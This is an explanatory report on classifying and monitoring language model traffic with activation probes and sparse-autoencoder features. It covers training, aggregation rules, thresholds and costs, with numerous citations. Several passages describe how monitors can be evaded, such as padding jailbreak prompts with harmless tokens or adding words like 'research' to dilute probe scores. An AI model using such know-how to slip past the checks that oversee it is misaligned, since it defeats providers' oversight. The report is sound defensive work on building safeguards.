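# Classifying and monitoring language model traffic with the model's internal activations

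## What are activations and features, and how can a monitor read them?

Companies that serve language models to the public check the traffic for misuse, personal data and misbehaviour by the model itself. They can give the text to a second model, which judges the user's request, the reply or both. They can also use an activation monitor, a small classifier that takes the served model's activations as its input. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the served model has already computed for every token while processing the text.

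### From a request to a reply

Suppose a user types "Which household chemicals should never be mixed?" A program called a tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. This sentence might become eight tokens, seven words and a question mark. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers learned in training.

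From this point each token has a running vector of its own, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Both parts read from the residual stream and add their result back to it. For one token, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ does this:

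$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and the other two terms are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward part. Because layers add to the stream, information from an early layer stays available to later ones unless one of them cancels it.

The vectors range from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. With one vector per token per layer, the eight-token question about chemicals produces 256 vectors, or about a million numbers.

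After the last layer $L$, the model rescales the final token's vector (LN, for layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\right)$$

The serving software picks a token from this distribution, perhaps "Bleach", appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. This repeats until the model produces an end marker. Every token of the reply gets its own activations too.

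In these models, a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The last token of the request is therefore the first whose vector can reflect the whole request. The activations of reply tokens can carry information about both the request and the reply so far.

### Why a concept can be a direction

The token "mixed" starts with the same vector in the question about chemicals and in "Which paint colours should never be mixed?" Some layers later the two vectors differ, because attention has added information from "chemicals" in one case and "paint" in the other. A monitor has to detect that difference in the vector's 4,096 numbers.

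There is no reason to expect a feature to correspond to any single number in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Individual coordinates therefore have no special status, so researchers look for directions, which may involve all the coordinates at once.

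A toy example with three numbers per token shows how a direction works. Let the activation at "mixed" be $(2, -1, 3)$ in the question about chemicals and $(1, 4, -0.5)$ in the question about paint, and let the direction for "hazardous substances" be $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The dot product multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds up the results:

- chemicals: $0.6 \times 2 + 0 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$
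- paint: $0.6 \times 1 + 0 \times 4 + 0.8 \times (-0.5) = 0.2$

The paint vector is longer, but it scores low because it points in a different direction. The question about chemicals is a sensible safety question, but it scores high because the topic is present. A provider that wants to catch poisoners needs a direction that separates their requests from this one. Harmless cases that look like harmful ones (hard negatives) make this separation difficult for any misuse monitor.

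Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer a reason why training would produce directions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They argue that most of a neural network's computation consists of linear functions, and that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction. Other ways of storing the concept would take more steps. Earlier evidence for directions came from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen".

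This general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence for and against it. The strong version, that models represent every concept they use as a direction, has counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues consider it hard to refute and not very informative, because finding a direction for one concept in one model does not show that the same will work for another concept or model. Even the analogies between words were fragile, with one well-known set of word vectors solving 75% of the problems on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

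A classifier's accuracy can depend as much on how the researcher defines the concept as on the model. In a small model that had learned the board game Othello from game records, linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy at distinguishing black stones from white. Accuracy rose to 99% at one of the middle layers when the classifiers instead distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's.

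The weak version is enough for a monitor, which needs only one direction that works for one concept at one layer of one model. But the evidence that the direction works has to come from that concept, layer and model, and somebody has to collect it again when the model changes.

### The linear probe

In the toy example the direction was simply given. A linear probe learns it from labelled examples. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define a probe on layer $k$ as $\text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$, with one output for each class. For a yes-or-no question this reduces to

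$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ is the direction, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the toy direction as $w$ and $b = -2$, the question about chemicals gets 0.83 and the question about paint 0.14. A probe on a single layer of Gaperon would consist of 4,096 weights and the constant. The question need not concern misuse. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses the example of a probe for whether the model's output will be in French.

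Fitting a probe is a convex problem, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. The probe also leaves the model as it was. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. (Which examples to train on, and how to turn scores for single tokens into a verdict on a whole text, are matters for the next section.)

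Reading activations can help even when the text is available, because a network's layers can make information easier to use, though they cannot add information about the text. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion, shown once as an image and once as a printout of the file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but someone who has to escape the lion can use only the image. On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw image got 99% of the test pictures wrong, while a probe after the last block of layers got 31% wrong.

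If a language model's layers make harmful intent easier to read in the same way, a probe can detect it using computation the model already does. The ResNet-50 results on photographs don't establish this, because that model had learned to predict the same categories the probes tested. A language model learns to predict the next token, so "this person is planning an attack" may not be as easy to read from its activations.

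### The sparse autoencoder

A probe answers the one question for which it has labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from activations without labels and learns a large dictionary of directions, a few of which are enough to rebuild any given activation approximately. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of the company Anthropic, and their formulas are typical. The encoder computes how active each dictionary entry $i$ is for an activation $x$:

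$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry is either silent or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of the entries' directions, each weighted by how active the entry is:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over many tokens:

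$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\text{dec}}_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the total strength of the active entries, and $\lambda$ controls its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild each activation using a little of every entry, and individual entries would have no specific meaning.

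Before the ReLU, each entry of the SAE's encoder computes a weighted sum plus a constant, as a linear probe does. But the SAE learns its weights by training to reconstruct activations, without labels for concepts such as malware or home addresses. After training, someone has to look at the texts on which an entry is active and name it.

The dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, usually many more. In a space of $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be at exact right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four of them as two pairs of opposite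 directions, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

This crowding, called superposition, makes an active concept's neighbours look faintly active too. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so this interference does little harm. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results from toy networks apply to real ones. But if language models do store concepts this way, a dictionary with only $n$ entries could not give each concept its own entry.

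In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries on a layer of 512 neurons. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. In each, fewer than 300 entries on average were active on any one token.

The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature. Lee and colleagues use it for any concept or relation in the input, while Bricken and colleagues use it for a meaningful direction in activation space. In an SAE, a feature is one entry in the dictionary, which is what "feature" means from here on. "Concept" means a property of the text, and "direction" means a direction in activation space. The three do not always correspond. For example, an SAE may have no separate feature for a given concept, and some of its features may not match any concept that a person can name.

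The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% of the variance is unavailable to a classifier that uses only their features. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Templeton and colleagues also asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to check whether four selected features were active on the right texts, and it judged that they were where their activity was strong. It was harder for them to measure whether a feature is active on all the text that fits its description, which affects how many harmful requests a monitor would miss. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature that was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other features covered the apostrophes in words like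 "don't" and "we'll", so a monitor that watched only the first feature would have missed those.

### Classifiers that read the text

The alternative to reading activations is a text classifier, a separate model that takes words as its input. An input classifier evaluates the request before the language model replies. An output classifier evaluates the reply alone, and an exchange classifier evaluates the request and reply together.

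The choice affects what a classifier can catch. "Keep the window shut and add the second bottle slowly" might come from a recipe for hair dye. After a request for a way to poison a flatmate, the same sentence would be part of the instructions for doing so. An output classifier can't tell the two apart because it doesn't see the request.

### Thresholds and errors

Probes, SAE-based classifiers and many text classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Suppose a provider tests a monitor on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges and gets these counts:

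| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The ten it misses are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The two figures need to be read together because a higher threshold can lower both. For example, it might reduce the false alarms from 20 to 5 and the harmful cases it catches from 90 to 70, giving a recall of 70% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

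Researchers often report the AUROC, a measure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless case (100,000 pairs in this test) in which the harmful case has the higher score. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but a provider has to run its monitor at a particular threshold, usually one with very few false alarms. Two monitors with the same AUROC can have quite different recall at such a threshold.

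### From diagnosis to safeguards

Probes began as diagnostic tools. Alain and Bengio proposed them in 2016 to understand what the layers of image classifiers were doing and to debug bad models. Researchers later applied them to language models, typically with one probe after each layer, as *LPASS* (2025) describes, to see where a model encodes simple properties such as the number of lines in a piece of code. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on small language models from the Pythia family, and Bricken and colleagues did the same on a one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues already listed monitoring a network for a specific feature as a possible use. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that the method also worked on a model in commercial use. They found features for deception and dangerous content, but called the research very preliminary and warned against reading much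 into the mere existence of such features. In 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported activation probes in their production systems.

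## How is a probe trained and run on live text?

To build a probe for misuse, a developer collects texts with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", runs them through the language model and saves the activations from one or more layers. The developer then fits the probe's weights to the labels and sets a threshold. After that, the probe can score new text as the model processes it. Most of this is routine machine learning. The main difficulty is that each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe scores every token.

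### Collecting labelled exchanges

Developers often have other language models write the training examples. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes at Anthropic on about 70,000 prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about building biological weapons. Claude models wrote the prompts following a document that set out permitted and restricted content. The researchers also varied the prompts, for example by translating them, enciphering them or adding a jailbreak (wording that gets around a model's safeguards).

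Generated training examples can contain single words that reveal their label. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to flag conversations that might lead to significant harm. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the examples relied too much on specific words. They then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They dropped examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words like "minor" or "trivial". This did not remove the problem entirely. The finished probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency".

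The number of training examples varies widely. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes for cyberattack requests on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used about a quarter of their data because using more did not improve the probe. They also tried replacing the yes-or-no labels with a large text classifier's scores, which worked about as well.

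### Storing the activations

McKenzie and colleagues monitored Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and produces 8,192 numbers per token at each layer. At two bytes per number, the activations for a 1,000-token text take up about 16 megabytes for one layer and about 1.3 gigabytes for all 80. They used a single layer, and storing their 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations cost less than $10 a month.

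Kramár and colleagues also recommend saving activations to disk when the probe reads one layer, because they can then test new designs quickly on small machines. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who read every layer, recommend recomputing the activations during training instead. Recomputing was much faster than moving that much data in and out of storage, and they could train several variants of the probe at once on the recomputed activations.

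Even a single layer's activations can take up too much memory when texts are long. Some prompts in the Gemini study ran to a million tokens, and the activations for the full set did not fit in the accelerator chips' memory. Training on the long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A probe that uses only the average activation of a text avoids the memory problem, since the developer needs to keep just one vector per text.

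### Choosing the layer

McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer by cross-validation, splitting the training data into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then fell slowly. They used layer 31, which an earlier run had favoured. Kramár and colleagues took the layer halfway through the model, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in early experiments that probes worked well right up to the final layer. The exact choice among the middle and later layers may therefore not matter much for this kind of concept.

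A probe can also read several layers at once. The developer joins a token's vectors from those layers end to end and fits a single list of weights. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of successful jailbreaks, and probes on fewer layers consistently missed more.

Most monitors read the residual stream, but a probe can instead read what the attention part or the feed-forward part of a layer adds to it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compared the three on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, using log-space AUROC, a variant of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. For chemical weapons, the feed-forward outputs beat the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 points. For biological weapons, the better of the two alternatives beat it by 1.5 to 3.6 points, and which one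 was better depended on the model. A developer who tests only the residual stream may therefore miss a more accurate probe.

### Fitting the weights and setting the threshold

The probe's raw score $z$, also known as a logit, becomes a probability $p = \sigma(z)$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy between this probability and the label $y$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

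$$\mathcal{L} = -\,y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

A harmful text with $p = 0.9$ adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with $p = 0.1$ adds 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore have the most influence on the weights.

The starting values of the weights make little difference for a plain linear probe, because its training problem is convex. They can matter for more elaborate probes, whose training problems are not convex. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data (labelled examples outside the training set). This reduced the weighted test error by a median of 0.003. Switching from a linear probe to the best design reduced it much more, from 0.064 to 0.025.

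However, their linear probes may have been at a disadvantage. On a set of public classification tasks, a linear probe trained with the same set-up reached a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression in earlier work had reached 0.94. Kramár and colleagues attribute this gap to learning rates and other settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. Some of the apparent advantage of other probe designs could therefore come from tuning.

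The last step before deployment is the threshold. For their laboratory comparisons, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set it so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Kramár and colleagues measured the error rate $E_i$ on several validation sets and chose the threshold $\theta$ with the lowest weighted average:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{\sum_i w_i\, E_i(\theta)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

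False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives (here, harmless security questions) 2. These weights reflect a policy that ordinary users should almost never trigger the probe, but that an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. The weight for missed attacks was originally 1, but it was raised because the probes were missing too many.

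### Turning token scores into one verdict

A probe scores each token, but training labels usually cover a whole exchange and don't mark where the harm begins. An exchange correctly labeled "harmful" might begin with questions about cleaning a bathroom and turn to poisoning a flatmate only near the end. Most of its tokens are harmless, and the same opening could belong to a harmless exchange. The developer therefore needs a rule that combines the token scores into one score, which can be compared with the label during training and with the threshold when the probe runs on live text.

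Let $z_t = w \cdot h_t + b$ be the score of token $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens. Suppose a harmful text has 1,000 tokens. Ten consecutive tokens in the middle score +6, and the other 990 score −2. In a harmless text of the same length, one token scores +6 and the rest score −2. With a threshold of 0, the overall score should be positive for the harmful text and negative for the harmless one.

| Rule | Score for the text | Ten tokens at +6 | One stray token at +6 |
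|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t$ | −1.92 | −1.99 |
| Last token | $z_T$ | −2 | −2 |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ | +6 | +6 |
| Exponential moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\max_t e_t$, with $e_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)e_{t-1}$ and $e_0 = 0$ | +5.99 | +2 |
| Softmax, $\phi = 1$ | $\sum_t a_t z_t$, with $a_t = e^{z_t/\phi} / \sum_s e^{z_s/\phi}$ | +5.74 | +3.99 |
| Rolling mean, $M = 10$ | $\max_t \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$ | +6 | −1.2 |

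The mean misses the harmful passage because 990 harmless tokens outweigh it. A threshold of −1.95 would separate these two texts, but in a text of 10,000 tokens the same passage would raise the mean only to −1.99. The maximum catches the passage in a text of any length, but the stray token also triggers it. Such false alarms become more likely as texts get longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by accident, the maximum flags about 1% of harmless texts of 1,000 tokens and almost all harmless texts of 900,000.

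At these settings, only the rolling mean classifies both texts correctly, and its result depends on the window length. Kramár and colleagues use 10 tokens, *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses 16, and McKenzie and colleagues use 40. With a 40-token window, the ten-token passage would average exactly 0 and no longer exceed the threshold. The moving average's result similarly depends on $\alpha$, the weight of the newest token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used 0.5 and averaged probabilities instead of raw scores. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and the average already settled at −2, the stray token would raise the average only to −1.2, but the ten-token passage would raise it to +3.2.

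In all these rules a single list of weights decides how harmful a token looks, and in the softmax rule also how much it counts. An attention probe learns two lists, $q$ for how much a token counts and $v$ for which way it points:

$$z = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} e^{q \cdot h_s}}$$

McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with a message that mentions a jammer. The word "jammer" gets a high score for stakes, but the probe gives more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classifies the message as low-stakes. This weighting can prevent a false alarm, but a user with bad intentions could also write "research".

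Attention weights still add up to 1 over the whole text, so a long text can dilute the weight on harmful tokens. Suppose each of the ten harmful tokens counts 100 times as much as a harmless one. The result is +2.0 in the text of 1,000 tokens but falls to −1.9 if the text has 100,000. In the Gemini study, an attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks in very long ones.

Kramár and colleagues designed the MultiMax probe to prevent this dilution. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives a shorter vector $y_t$. Several heads, each with its own weights $v_j$, then pick out their highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

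$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{H} \max_t\,(v_j \cdot y_t)$$

Extra harmless tokens cannot lower a maximum, but they can produce a stray high score. The probe that the authors selected for further experiments combines attention with a rolling window. For one head, the score is

$$z = \max_t \frac{\sum_{s=t-M+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_s}\,(v \cdot y_s)}{\sum_{s=t-M+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_s}}$$

with $M = 10$ and ten heads by default. The attention weights now compete only within ten tokens, so the length of the rest of the text does not dilute them.

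### Which rule works best?

Published comparisons disagree about last-token probes. McKenzie and colleagues found that these were consistently poor, while attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with small differences between them. They suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which scores activations by their position along a direction for harmfulness, reports better results from the last token than from the mean. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) were 86.3 for the last token and 84.1 for the mean. The last token can draw on everything before it, which would explain the result. But an attacker can choose how a prompt ends, and adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered the last-token score to 81.5.

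One remedy is for the provider to add its own ending to the text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a question about whether the text contained harmful biological information and read the activation at the end of the question. This worked about as well as the exponential moving average, and both worked better than the mean. It takes more compute than an ordinary probe because the model has to process the extra tokens.

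In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes did consistently worse than probes that took the mean, especially on long replies. The probes' inputs were each activation's distances to a set of reference examples, so the result may not carry over to raw activations.

Text length probably explains part of the disagreement. According to He and colleagues, the conversations that McKenzie and colleagues used average about 300 tokens, while exchanges about chemical and biological weapons average about 3,000. Averaging over the whole text is much less of a handicap at 300 tokens than at 3,000. A developer should therefore compare the rules on texts as long as those the monitor will process.

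### Training for a verdict at every token

The rules so far can be applied after a text ends, but a monitor that is supposed to interrupt a harmful reply needs a usable score at every token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain why the obvious training method, which gives each token the label of its exchange, goes wrong. Suppose a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same harmless words. Those words are labelled 1 in the harmful exchange and 0 in the harmless one, so training pushes the probability towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, when it should be close to 0.

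They made two changes. First, they averaged the logits over a sliding window of $M = 16$ tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

A single token with a freak score now has little effect, and the probe has to find evidence of harm in several tokens in a row. Secondly, they weighted the loss at each position by a softmax of the averaged logits:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

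Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the cross-entropy between the exchange's label and $\sigma(\bar z_t)$. The temperature $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

Suppose the numbers from the example are now averaged logits. In a harmful exchange the label is 1, so the 990 positions at −2 count as errors. With equal weights the loss would be 2.1, almost all of it from these positions, and training would push their scores up. With the softmax weights, the ten positions at +6 carry 97% of the weight and the loss is only 0.07, so the probe can leave the harmless opening at −2 with little effect on the loss.

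If the exchange is harmless and the ten high scores are a mistake, the softmax weighting instead raises the loss, from 0.19 with equal weights to 5.8. This large penalty is deliberate, because in live use one false alarm blocks the rest of the reply. The weights depend on the logit's sign as well as its size, because weighting by size alone would have penalised confident "harmless" scores before any harm appears.

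To test the changes, they used about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to attack the model had tried to obtain information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these attackers had contributed to the training data. Each change by itself reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together reduced it most. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones were worse.

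The softmax loss also beat two alternatives based on the highest probability so far. One used this running maximum from the start, which can make training difficult because only one position at a time affects the weights. The other moved gradually from the ordinary probability to the maximum. These comparisons all used a fixed set of attacks aimed at earlier systems, so they show which training method works better on that set, but not how well the probe resists someone trying to defeat it.

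He and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, argue that the softmax loss still lets a few technical terms dominate, which causes false alarms in legitimate conversations about biology or chemistry. They replaced it with the average of the eight highest-scoring windows and added a penalty for uneven scores within harmless exchanges. On the chemical weapons data, log-space AUROC rose from 78.9% to 81.7% on Llama 3.1, from 73.5% to 76.2% on Qwen3 and from 76.4% to 78.1% on Gemma 2, although the gain on Llama is about as large as the variation between training runs. On the shorter high-stakes conversations, the improvement was at most 1.1 points.

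Because the windows overlap, one token with a very high score raises all 16 windows that contain it, and the eight best windows can all depend on that token. This limits how much the change can reduce the influence of a single word. He and colleagues report that performance still deteriorates in long professional conversations full of specialist terms.

### Scoring tokens as they appear

Once the probe is in use, its weights no longer change. Each time the model processes a token, the monitoring software reads the activation, computes $z_t$, updates a running score and compares that score with the threshold. It can then discard the activation. If the score exceeds the threshold, the provider can stop the reply or send the exchange to a classifier that uses more compute.

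A probe needs to store very little between tokens. A maximum requires one number, and a rolling mean requires the last few scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe with a sliding window but run it with an exponential moving average, because that requires storing only one number. They had not tried the moving average in training, so the probe runs under a slightly different rule from the one used to train it.

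An attention probe might seem to need all earlier tokens again each time, since every new token changes the weights of the others. Kramár and colleagues show that it does not. If $A_t$ is the score after $t$ tokens and $Z_t$ is the sum of $e^{q \cdot y_s}$ so far, the update is

$$Z_{t+1} = Z_t + e^{q \cdot y_{t+1}}, \qquad A_{t+1} = A_t + \frac{e^{q \cdot y_{t+1}}}{Z_{t+1}}\,\bigl(v \cdot y_{t+1} - A_t\bigr)$$

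Two numbers per head are enough, however long the text is. (In practice the software stores the logarithm of $Z_t$, because $Z_t$ itself can become too large.)

A live monitor raises an alarm the first time its running score crosses the threshold. This makes even a mean probe sensitive to stray tokens near the start of a text. If the first two tokens score −2 and the third +6, the running mean is +0.67, which sets off an alarm with a threshold of 0 after only three tokens. A developer can avoid this by making the monitor wait for a minimum number of tokens. The training loss in *Constitutional Classifiers++* likewise leaves out the positions before the first full window, except in texts shorter than one window.

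### What a probe costs per token

A linear probe on activations of width 8,192 multiplies 8,192 pairs of numbers and adds up the results, about 16,000 operations per token. The model's forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ for a model with 70 billion parameters, so the probe adds roughly one part in 8.5 million to the computation. McKenzie and colleagues give 8,192 to 16,384 operations per token for their probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The lower figure is for the mean probe, which can add up the activations first and apply its weights once at the end.

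More elaborate probes still take little compute. A linear probe on all 80 layers would need about 1.3 million operations per token, or one part in 107,000 of the model's own computation. The Gemini design, which uses a small network with two layers of 100 units, would need about 1.7 million on activations of width 8,192, nearly all of them in the network's first layer.

A separate text classifier takes far more computation than a probe, even when the classifier is small. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a pass through the much smaller Gemma 3 4B takes about 8 billion. They assume the larger model has 46 layers of width 4,096, but McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers of width 5,376. With those figures, the probe would need about 667,000 operations per token, still about 12,000 times fewer than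 the small classifier.

These figures assume that the model is already running and that the monitoring software can access its activations. They also exclude training, which takes little compute for a single-layer probe. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on one graphics processor to train a probe on stored activations. Computing for their whole project cost about $7,000, including failed experiments and the text classifiers they trained for comparison.

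## Do sparse-autoencoder features classify better than raw activations?

A developer who has a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a model can train a probe on the SAE's features instead of the raw activations. A feature might represent "mentions of dangerous pathogens", while individual raw activations have no meaning on their own. Researchers therefore hoped that SAE probes would need fewer examples and rely less on accidental patterns in the training data. In 2024 Anthropic reported some advantages for SAE probes on prompts about bioweapons. Most later comparisons found that a good raw probe does at least as well, although there are exceptions. Features have been more useful for finding faults in training data.

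### Anthropic's test on bioweapons prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features and on raw activations to separate harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They called the work preliminary. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets were too, except for one written by humans.

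Both probes were logistic regressions on the middle layer of the residual stream, but with different penalties on the weights. The SAE probe had an L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$, which sets most weights to exactly zero and so limits the number of features used. The raw probe had an L2 penalty, $\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$, which shrinks all the weights without removing any. The researchers chose $\lambda$ for each probe on validation data.

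To turn token scores into one verdict, they either used the last token or took each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, which is called max-pooling:

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i \max_t f_i(h_t)$$

With max-pooling, features did slightly better than raw activations on the synthetic sets, both for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3 Sonnet with an SAE of 1 million features. On the human-written prompts, however, the raw-activation probe did slightly better for Sonnet. Max-pooling gives the feature probe about 100 times as many active features per prompt as the last token does, so the probe may have fitted peculiarities of the synthetic data.

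The SAE probe's clearest advantage was on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Its AUROC on these prompts was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw probe. In one example, the raw probe's classification of a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia changed when the question was written in text-message shorthand, while the SAE probe classified both versions as harmless.

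Biology data made up 90% of that SAE's training mix, so it was not a general-purpose SAE. Adding biology text to the SAE's training improved results on every test set except the human-written prompts. The SAE and the probe also needed training data with the same conversation markers used in the language model's own training.

An SAE rebuilds each activation only approximately, so the researchers checked whether the reconstruction error (the part the features leave out) was useful. They trained a separate probe on the error and gave its output to the SAE probe as an extra input. Where the SAE probe had done worse than the raw-activation probe, it now matched it. But a probe on the error alone also did about as well as the other two. This may be because the sparsity penalty makes every feature less active than it should be, which leaves traces of all of them in the error.

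The most useful finding, which came from inspecting the SAE probe's features, was that both probes had learned an accidental pattern in the synthetic data. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on instructions for academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless, although formatting has little to do with how dangerous a request is. The raw probe relied on the same cue, because adding formatting instructions to harmful prompts made both probes rate almost all of them harmless.

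When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the SAE probe, it did worse on most of the synthetic test sets. Those sets probably contained the same cue, in which case good test scores would have hidden the fault. The researchers also searched for cues starting from the raw probe's largest weights and found polite phrases, which had much less effect on either probe.

### A comparison on 113 tasks

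Anthropic's comparison covered one topic. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and publicly available SAEs, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

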